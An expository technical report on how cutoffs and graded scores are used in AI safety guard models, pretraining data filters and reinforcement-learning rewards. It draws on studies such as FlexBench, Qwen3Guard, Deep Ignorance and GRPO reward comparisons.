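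Some of the disagreement between annotators could be carelessness. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs of carelessness in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 42.6% of the contested posts in the test set, the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. When two annotators labeled one of these posts differently, 58.2% of the time more than half of the words that either had highlighted were highlighted by both. They seem to have noticed the same thing and drawn the line between offensive and hate speech in different places, though three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

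Training on vote shares instead of majority labels did not make the model more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on each, and both matched the majority label on about 58% of contested posts and 80% of unanimous ones. The model trained on vote shares was less confident when it was wrong. On mistakes between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

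Accuracy is a poor test here because the majority label depends partly on luck. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing "hate speech" and a 40% chance of choosing "offensive", a panel of three will have a majority for "hate speech" 65% of the time. Even a model that predicted those chances exactly could match the panel's label at most 65% of the time. But the gains from training on vote shares can be small on other measures too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of Arabic sexism detection, found that this training had more effect on where the predictions matched the annotators than on how closely they matched overall.

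Developers may not need to retrain. Bisharat and colleagues found that calibrating a majority-trained model afterwards gave most of the improvement in matching the annotators' votes, and that training on the votes added a little more. This held for datasets about severity, abuse and irony. The table above suggests that calibration works because the yes-or-no score is a stretched version of the share. A correction can partly undo the stretching if someone has kept the votes for enough comments to fit the correction.

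But the severity model in that study had learned from three grades. A correction cannot recover grades that the labels never contained.

### One line in the labels

Suppose careful annotators grade texts as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme, and a dataset then labels everything above benign "unsafe". A model that learns from those labels estimates one quantity:

score = P(severity is low or worse)

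A looser policy, under which only high and extreme texts are unsafe, needs P(severity is high or worse). These are different points on the text's exceedance curve, and the labels contain information about only one of them. In this invented example, the first five rows show the probability of each grade, given all the information a model can extract from the text.

| | Blunt insult | Veiled threat |
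|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Low | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Extreme | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Chance of low or worse | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chance of moderate or worse | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Chance of high or worse | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The model scores the insult at 0.99 and the threat at 0.90. If a developer raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.95 to loosen the policy, the system will still block the insult but let the threat through. A looser policy should allow the insult and block the threat, but no cutoff on this score can do that. Tightening a policy causes a similar problem, because a model that learned only where "high" begins will score most mild insults near 0, along with most harmless texts.

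*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real guard models. The paper assembled 988 chatbot responses with human-checked severity levels. For privacy, for example, level 1 covers discussion and level 4 covers instructions that a reader could act on. Meta's LlamaGuard3 gave unsafe responses an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at every level, and the average did not rise steadily with severity. These averages presumably cover only the responses the model flagged, since it flagged just 10% of level-1 responses.

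For 279 of the prompts, Yin and colleagues had several responses of different severity. LlamaGuard3's probabilities put the responses in the wrong order for 56 of those prompts, and those of their own guard, BingoGuard, did so for 80. BingoGuard had also learned to name severity levels as a separate task, which it did with an average F1 of 78.4 out of 100. It had evidently learned a good deal about severity, but much of that was missing from its "unsafe" probability. Yin and colleagues suspect that training on "safe" and "unsafe" alone is the cause.

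Moving a cutoff can still work well when people differ only in how readily they object. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* had 17,280 people rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They disagreed to some degree about 85% of the comments, though the sample deliberately included many contested ones. When Perspective API gave a comment a 90% likelihood of toxicity, only half the participants agreed. Choosing a separate Perspective cutoff for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, while choosing one for each demographic group improved it by 22%. A personal cutoff helps because people are judging roughly the same thing, whereas a policy that tolerates insults but forbids threats requires a different judgment.

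Some products rely on a movable cutoff to switch between policies. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard that computes the probability of "unsafe" and lets each customer choose a cutoff, such as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For English, the paper reports one F1 score per dataset, so the results don't show whether the guard follows a stricter or looser policy when a customer changes the cutoff.

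### FlexBench moves the line

To test this, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from public datasets, sorted into the five severity tiers used above. A language model proposed a label for each text, human annotators checked it in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled any differences. Half the texts are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. The benchmark applies three regimes. The strict regime accepts only benign texts, the moderate regime also accepts low-severity ones, and the loose regime accepts everything below high severity.

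For each regime, the researchers replaced the older guards' default cutoffs with the cutoff on the "unsafe" probability that gave the highest F1 on a separate validation set. The table shows the results for two of those guards and for FlexGuard, the researchers' own model, whose cutoffs they chose the same way. The row for flagging everything can be calculated from the share of unsafe texts.

| F1 (out of 100) | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
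|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are unsafe | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Flag everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |
| Prompts: Qwen3Guard | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |
| Prompts: WildGuard | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 |
| Prompts: FlexGuard | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 |
| Responses: Qwen3Guard | 69.16 | 81.16 | 79.52 |
| Responses: WildGuard | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| Responses: FlexGuard | 75.81 | 82.68 | 82.38 |

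On prompts, the score of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, fell by 15.95 points from the strict regime to the loose one. Ding and colleagues describe this as a 19.2% drop, relative to the strict score. WildGuard's score fell more, by about 25%.

These drops exaggerate the problem, because F1 falls as unsafe texts become rarer, and they are half as common in the loose regime as in the strict one. A guard that caught 85% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones in every regime would have F1 scores of about 83, 78 and 69, from strictest to loosest. Those scores are close to Qwen3Guard's on prompts, even though such a guard would have adapted to each policy equally well.

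Comparing two guards within one regime avoids this difficulty. On prompts, FlexGuard was only 1 point ahead of Qwen3Guard in the strict regime, but 8 points ahead in the moderate regime and 11 in the loose one. This pattern would fit if Qwen3Guard had learned a strict boundary between safe and harmful prompts and its scores carried little information beyond that. On responses, the gap was widest in the strict regime, at almost 7 points, and under 3 in the other two, so Qwen3Guard seems to have learned a looser boundary for responses.

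WildGuard's results on responses are less informative, because its scores in the strict and moderate regimes are exactly those of a guard that flags everything. The search for a cutoff probably went wrong, since WildGuard's default verdicts had an F1 of 77.54 in the moderate regime. Failures to adapt can also occur without cutoffs. GPT-5, which received written instructions for each regime instead of a cutoff, scored 70.95, 77.56 and 71.29 on prompts.

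### Training a guard on graded scores

FlexGuard's training begins with ordinary datasets labeled "safe" or "unsafe". A large language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, reads each text along with a written rubric and gives it a raw score from 0 to 100. The researchers then adjust that score so that it can't contradict the original label:

- if the label is "safe", target = 0.4 × raw score
- if the label is "unsafe", target = 40 + 0.6 × raw score

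A raw score of 50 becomes 20 for a text labeled safe and 70 for a text labeled unsafe. The old boundary between safe and unsafe is therefore at 40 on the new scale, which adds grades on both sides.

FlexGuard first learns to imitate the written reasons and scores. In a second stage it earns a reward for naming the right category of harm, plus an amount that depends on its error:

score reward = 2 − 4 × |predicted score − target| / largest possible error

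For a target of 70, the largest possible error is 70. A prediction of 60 earns 1.43, and a prediction of 0 earns −2.

Ding and colleagues also trained simpler versions to see which steps mattered. On prompts, a model trained on the yes-or-no labels had an average F1 of 64.3 across the three regimes. Another version was trained on random scores, drawn high for unsafe texts and low for safe ones. Its average was almost the same, at 64.6, but its F1 in its worst regime was lower, at 51.9 compared with 59.5. A continuous output evidently helps only if the training data contain real differences of degree. Training on the judge's adjusted scores raised the average to 77.9, and the full second stage raised it to 81.8. Leaving the score out of the reward, so that only the category counted, lowered the average to 69.7.

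Training on grades made little difference on tests with a fixed harm threshold. On five public sets of prompts with their original labels, FlexGuard's average F1 was 84.0, compared with 84.4 for BingoGuard. On responses, FlexGuard scored 88.3, slightly higher than the best rival's 87.6.

FlexGuard can only be as good as the judge scores it imitates. On 1,000 texts that people labeled from scratch, the judge matched their labels for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, and the adjustment raised this by about two points. The judge was better at ranking texts, with a rank correlation above 0.8 between its scores and the human tiers, where 1 would mean identical order. A developer can therefore expect a text that scores 90 to be worse than one that scores 30, but can be less confident that a 42 is worse than a 38, even though a cutoff of 40 separates them. The choice of judge also matters.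 GPT-5 matched the human labels on only about half the texts, so training on its scores would have given FlexGuard a noticeably different scale.

FlexGuard also had an advantage on FlexBench because its training scores were based on the same rubric that the benchmark's annotators used, while guards such as WildGuard were trained on other definitions of harm. Part of its lead may come from this shared rubric, and testing the guards on tiers from an unrelated group would show how much. All the texts were also in English.

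### Qwen3Guard's controversial label

The Qwen team took a different approach to the same problem. Its guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. Few training examples had that label to begin with, so the team, as it explains in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), used disagreement between models to find more:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
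2. Train two sets of models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one set is strict and the other lenient.
3. Let both label the texts in B, and mark a text "controversial" if their verdicts conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, then use a larger model to correct errors in the labels.

The second step works because scores depend on the training mixture, as described in the previous section. Doubling the safe examples would lower a score of 0.6 to 0.43, changing the verdict to "safe" at a cutoff of 0.5. The Qwen team found this effect in early experiments, but it describes the final method with the proportions reversed, so that extra safe examples produce the strict model.

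"Controversial" therefore marks texts near the guard's original decision boundary, where a modest change in the training mixture reverses the classification. People may well disagree about many of these texts. But a text can also get this label because it is confusing, and a text that everyone agrees is mildly harmful may not get it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, also turned disagreement between models into grades, for conversations about images. They ran three existing guards on each request or response. One guard had three possible verdicts and the others had two. They sorted the twelve possible combinations into five levels, with unanimous verdicts at the ends. When annotators compared texts one level apart, they picked the higher-level text as riskier 61.8% of the time and called many of the other pairs a tie. When the texts were two or more levels apart, they picked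 the higher-level text 80.2% of the time. Disagreement between guards therefore gives some information about risk, but only weak information about small differences.

Qwen3Guard lets users choose between a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. Wang and Li object that each mode treats all controversial texts the same way, so a company can't be strict about fraud and relaxed about politics. The two modes are more useful for measuring where other datasets separate safe from unsafe texts.

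### Datasets with different lines

The table gives the F1 scores of the largest Qwen3Guard model on five public sets of prompts.

| Dataset | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The columns differ only in how they treat the "controversial" label. Counting controversial texts as safe instead of unsafe lowers the score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by 14 on ToxicChat. Many texts that Qwen3Guard considers controversial must count as unsafe in Aegis and as safe in ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset, so a guard with a single threshold has to do badly on at least one of them. When the Qwen team trained a smaller model without the controversial label, it scored 86.1 on Aegis and 71.1 on ToxicChat. With the label, and with controversial texts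 counted as safe or unsafe depending on which worked better for each dataset, it scored 90.9 and 80.9.

However, choosing the better mode after seeing the results favors the model. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for its largest model on seven English prompt datasets, using whichever mode did better on each. With either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival without a choice of modes. A company would need to know in advance which mode fits its policy.

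The datasets differ less on responses than on prompts. On six of the seven English response sets, the two modes were within two points of each other. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets label a risky prompt unsafe so that it can be blocked before the chatbot answers, while others let it pass because the chatbot may still answer it safely. That difference matters less once there is an answer to judge.

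*CourtGuard* (2026) audited such conflicts by checking samples from several benchmarks against one policy and changing the labels that didn't fit. Some of the relabeled texts discussed a dangerous subject without helping anyone act on it. Others gave security advice that an attacker could also use, or opened with a refusal and then answered. The researchers stress that the original labels were not necessarily wrong, since the datasets may have followed different policies.

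These differences also affect what developers train their guards to flag. Yin and colleagues found that adding level-1 responses to BingoGuard's training data as "unsafe" examples improved its results on their own test but worsened its results on other benchmarks, probably because such responses count as safe under other policies. They left those examples out of the final yes-or-no training data, and BingoGuard flags only 19% of level-1 responses.

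## Filtering training data at a cutoff

When developers delete the pretraining documents that score at or above a cutoff, the model can't learn to imitate those documents, but it also doesn't learn to avoid similar wording.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed "not safe for work" content from a new model's training data. Developers can also adopt a filter whose cutoff someone else chose. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, ran two classifiers at the default thresholds their makers released. One, from the Dolma pretraining recipe, was trained on Jigsaw's labeled comments.

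### What a lower cutoff removes

If the scores are calibrated, documents that score s include (1 − s) / s acceptable ones for every harmful one. That ratio is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 1 at 0.5, 4 at 0.2 and 19 at 0.05. Each further reduction in the cutoff therefore removes more acceptable documents for every harmful one.

The table shows this for an invented collection of 100,000 documents. For simplicity, every acceptable document in it that scores 0.1 or more is a medical page, a court record, a post in a minority dialect, or counter-speech (a reply that quotes abuse to condemn it).

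| Score | Harmful | Medical | Legal | Dialect | Counter-speech | Acceptable per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 380 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 600 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 140 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 800 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 4 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7 removes another 400 harmful documents and 100 acceptable ones. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 removes another 1,000 harmful documents, but also 4,000 acceptable ones, almost half of them medical. At a cutoff of 0.1, 64% of all the documents the filter removes are acceptable.

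### Toxicity filters from 2021 to 2023

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how such filters affect a model. They deleted documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, at five Perspective API cutoffs and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on what remained. The toxic output columns give the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. The last two columns give percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered data.

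| Cutoff | Data kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, other prompts | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3 | 41.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1 | 40.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

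Toxic output fell almost every time the cutoff was lowered. The models' ability to recognize toxicity, measured after fine-tuning each one for that task, declined slowly down to a cutoff of 0.5 and then dropped sharply. Almost all of the sharp drop came from DynaHate, a dataset of deliberately difficult examples. The drop was smaller on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books and research papers, where a cutoff of 0.3 reduced recognition by 2.7%.

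A stricter filter also leaves less text to learn from, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge could explain the weaker question answering. The loss of text can't easily explain the weaker recognition, because recognition improved by 1.8% when they deleted pages that a classifier rated as low quality, which left only 46% of the data. Deleting the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores improved recognition by 1.4% but also increased toxic output by about 16%.

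In an earlier experiment, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 at much lower Perspective cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They report that only 0.6% of documents in C4 score 0.5 or more, so at least 96% of the documents removed at the 0.2 cutoff had scored below 0.5. The same cutoff can remove very different shares of different collections. A cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data in Longpre's version of C4, probably partly because that version included pages with words from a list of obscenities, which the original C4 leaves out.

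Welbl's mildest filter reduced toxicity the most relative to the amount of text it removed. When trained on unfiltered data, the model produced at least one toxic continuation among 25 for 87% of toxic prompts. Deleting 15% of the training documents lowered this to 63%, while deleting 78% lowered it only to 41%.

The strictest filter also left the model only about as good at predicting text in general as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal signals had an F1 of 0.73, down from 0.78 without filtering.

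Both teams used Perspective to filter the data and to grade the results, so a model could have improved its grade by avoiding whatever Perspective tends to flag. Human raters in Welbl's study confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. But their ratings showed that Perspective's high scores were less reliable for detoxified models and that, after the strongest measures, most of the outputs Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5.

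### Text by and about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of African American English and harmless mentions of identity, so a filter deletes such text more often than other acceptable text, and the model sees less of it in training. African American English was already scarce, making up only 0.07% of C4 before filtering.

Welbl and colleagues tested their models on tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans. The unfiltered model already predicted the African American English tweets less well, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77. Filtering increased the loss on both groups, but more on African American English.

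The effect of filtering also depended on the subject of the text. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss was higher for the sentences about women than for those about men. Of the ethnic groups in the test, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering but the largest increase after it. The filter therefore created new disparities and widened an old one.

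Filtering made the model's continuations of tweets less toxic in both dialects. Average toxicity, as judged by human raters on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. With only 100 samples per group, the remaining difference means little. Filtering harms people who write in African American English because it makes the model worse at predicting their language.

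The same pattern appears when developers reduce toxicity after pretraining. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried several methods on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One was to continue training it on comments labeled nontoxic. They had first removed the borderline comments, which between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic.

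Their tests included tweets in African American English paired with White-aligned versions of the same tweets, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose more on African American English and on tweets that mentioned minority identities than on White-aligned English. With a method that steers the model's internal signals, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

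Stronger detoxification widened the gap. As the researchers increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the White-aligned figure to almost 400 times. These two methods change a finished model's output and delete no training data, so the results don't predict how large a pretraining filter's effect would be. But they do support Xu and colleagues' explanation that the bias comes from the toxicity labels that all the methods share.

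### Adding toxic text

Removing toxic text from training data can also make a model harder to detoxify later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, so that the posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They then reduced toxicity by steering, which means finding the directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to toxicity and pushing the signals the other way as the model writes.

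| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before steering, and much less toxic afterwards. Strong steering damaged its general predictions more, so the fairest comparison is at a similar loss. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85. The C4 model needed strong steering to reach a toxicity of 19.8, at a loss of 2.88.

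Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan data and rose with more. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave a similar result. Toxicity was 38.9 with no 4chan data, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. Adding 4chan data helped little with ordinary fine-tuning, where toxicity fell from 39.3 to 37.5 at best.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents a rare concept with directions it also uses for unrelated concepts, so suppressing the rare concept also damages those concepts. More training examples give the rare concept a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal signals of a model trained on data that included 4chan than from those of a model trained without it.

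Posts from 4chan are more extreme than the borderline pages that a slightly higher cutoff would keep, so this experiment did not test different cutoffs. The models with 4chan data also trained on more text in total, and no comparison group trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts.

Developers can also keep a document and tell the model how toxic the document is. Li and colleagues compared two such methods from earlier work by Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues. One attached the numerical toxicity score to the text, and the other attached a sentence calling the text toxic or non-toxic. The numerical method resulted in a toxicity of 22.0 on one test and 28.3 on another, compared with 19.0 and 30.1 for the sentence method. Keeping the exact score therefore had no clear advantage in this comparison, although the methods also differed in how they presented the information.

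### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked better against technical knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. Search each document for 6,178 technical terms and keep it if it contains fewer than two.
2. Send the remaining documents to a classifier, which splits long ones into chunks, and delete a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105.

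The filter's first stage caught 8.42% of the documents for the main part of training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final part with more scientific text. One version of the filter deleted every document caught. Another did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it deleted only 4.96% of the documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

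| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, choices hidden | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Both filters brought the model's accuracy close to chance when it couldn't see the answer choices, and neither did much harm to its general abilities. The classifier kept almost half of the final-stage documents that the list of terms would have deleted, with little effect on the biology scores. Both filtered models also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

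By the cost rule, a cutoff of 0.0105 on a calibrated score would mean that keeping a dangerous document is 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of deleting too much. They also trained a model with the classifier's cutoff at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main part of training and 2.02% in the final stage. But they didn't test that model, so the study doesn't show whether the cutoff had to be as low as 0.0105.

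Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did vary the cutoff, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then measured how well the resulting models predicted medical and biology text, aiming to reduce medical ability while preserving biology ability. For the same loss of medical ability, deleting individual tokens reduced biology ability less than deleting whole documents, because the filter could remove a medical sentence and keep the text around it.

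Rathi and Radford filtered the training data for their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at the cutoff that gave the classifier its highest F1. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. They also found that a poor classifier could still filter effectively at a lower cutoff if the model was trained with enough computing power.

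### Offensive tone and technical facts

The benefits of toxic data are compatible with the success of the biology filter because the two results concern different targets. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special facts. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words that remain in any collection, but it can't easily work out an unfamiliar laboratory procedure from them.

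The results fit this explanation. Welbl's strictest filter deleted 78% of documents, and the model still produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts. O'Brien's filters deleted less than 10% and reduced one biology score to chance. The contrast is large, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. O'Brien's team also examined models that Pratyush Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. Filtering didn't consistently make those models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

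The two targets also differ in what a model must distinguish in order to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. Toxicity is harder to recognize because the same words can be abusive in one sentence and harmless in another.

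The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes a whole subject may later struggle to train the model to distinguish topics within it. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed did badly even at the simpler task, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Deleting examples also has a different effect from penalizing outputs in reinforcement learning. A penalty may work better if the model already represents the unwanted kind of answer clearly, as Li's results suggest for toxicity. But the model can retain the underlying knowledge, and someone with access to its parameters can often bring it back by fine-tuning, which they couldn't do if the model had never learned it because the examples were deleted. Keeping toxic text therefore makes more sense when the developer controls the finished model and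 will detoxify it. Without steering, Li's 4chan model produces more toxic output than the model trained on C4 alone.

Even among offensive or disturbing material, filtering can help more with some categories than others. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that unsafe training images strongly increased nudity and sexual content in the output but had little effect on hate or self-harm. It recommends strict filters for the categories where training examples matter most and other safeguards for the rest. A single harm score with one cutoff doesn't allow this, because it removes hateful and sexual images at the same score regardless of how much removing each one helps.

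## Pass-or-fail rewards and graded rewards in reinforcement learning

If a judge gives each of a model's answers a harm probability p, a developer can use 1 − p as the reward in reinforcement learning, or set the reward to 1 when p is below a cutoff and 0 otherwise. These two rewards can lead to different models even when the judge is the same.

### How group-based training works

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used training program, describes the procedure:

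1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge or an automatic check gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The final number is the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage has a larger effect.

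As a formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

An answer's reward therefore matters only relative to the other answers in its group. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a risky request, and the judge gives all of them a harm probability below 0.5.

| Harm probability p | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage | Reward 1 − p | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.93 |
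| 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | +0.87 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.73 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | +0.53 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | +0.27 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.93 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | −2.13 |

With the pass-or-fail reward, every answer's reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from the group. With 1 − p, the update favors the five safest answers and discourages the one that scored 0.48 most strongly. If that answer had scored 0.51, the pass-or-fail reward would have given it an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven an advantage of +0.38, including the one that scored 0.30.

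A group in which every answer fails also gives no signal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this problem "advantage collapse". It was severe in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), where only 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward under a pass-or-fail scheme. The model wrote answers in groups of six, so at most 21 of about 1,000 groups could have given a signal. An answer that scored 0.92 on the grading rubric received zero, the same as a useless one. Graded rewards gave some credit to 62.2% of answers.

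### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two rewards for safety training. The experiments used Hugging Face's program with its default GRPO settings and group-normalized rewards, so the setup divides by each group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how strongly a group affects the model, but not the relative weight of the answers within it. Suppose seven refusals each have a harm probability of 0.01 and one answer has 0.06. With 1 − p as the reward, the answer at 0.06 scores only 0.044 below the average, but the standard deviation is also small, so its advantage is −2.65. A single failure in a group with seven passes gets the same advantage under the pass-or-fail reward. Without the division, the failure's advantage would be 20 times as large as that of the answer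 at 0.06.

Lee and colleagues found that, early in training, groups that carried a signal had an average standard deviation of about 0.41 with the pass-or-fail reward and 0.06 with the probability reward. They describe the pass-or-fail signal as oversized. But dividing by the standard deviation should cancel most of that difference, so the more important differences are how many groups carry a signal and which answers are favored within each group.

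Hugging Face warns that dividing rewards by their standard deviation can bias training according to prompt difficulty. This drawback applies to both kinds of reward. When a model almost always passes or almost always fails, its rewards vary little, so the division magnifies the rare exception. With graded rewards, the division can also magnify tiny score differences that are only noise in the judge.

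### Step, straight line and hinge

A pass-or-fail reward is a step, and 1 − p is a straight line. A hinge combines them, with a flat part on one side of the cutoff and a slope on the other. With a cutoff of 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the three shapes are:

- step: 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0
- straight line: 1 − p
- hinge: 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 2 × (1 − p)

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a step and a hinge. The step is a safety reward, in which refusing counts in the model's favor for harmful requests and against it for ordinary ones. The hinge is a helpfulness reward, added for ordinary requests, that equals the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the group average. Answers below the average get no helpfulness reward, so the model isn't penalized for a weak but harmless answer.

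The table shows the advantages under each of the three shapes for a group of four answers: one far below the cutoff, one just below it, one just above it and one far above it.

| Harm probability | Step | Straight line | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +1.00 | +1.34 | +0.59 |
| 0.49 | +1.00 | +0.10 | +0.59 |
| 0.51 | −1.00 | +0.04 | +0.55 |
| 0.99 | −1.00 | −1.48 | −1.73 |

Only the step suppresses the answer at 0.51, and it suppresses the answer at 0.99 equally strongly. The line makes the answer at 0.51 slightly more probable and the hinge makes it considerably more probable, because the answer at 0.99 lowers the group's average reward. The step and the hinge reward the answers at 0.10 and 0.49 equally, while the line rewards the one at 0.10 much more.

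The advantages change once the model stops writing answers like the one at 0.99. For the remaining three answers, the line gives advantages of +1.41, −0.65 and −0.76, so it now suppresses both answers near the cutoff. The step and the hinge each give +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. They match because dividing by the standard deviation makes the hinge's penalty of 0.02 as large as the step's penalty of 1. The hinge therefore penalizes answers just above the cutoff lightly only while the group contains a worse answer.

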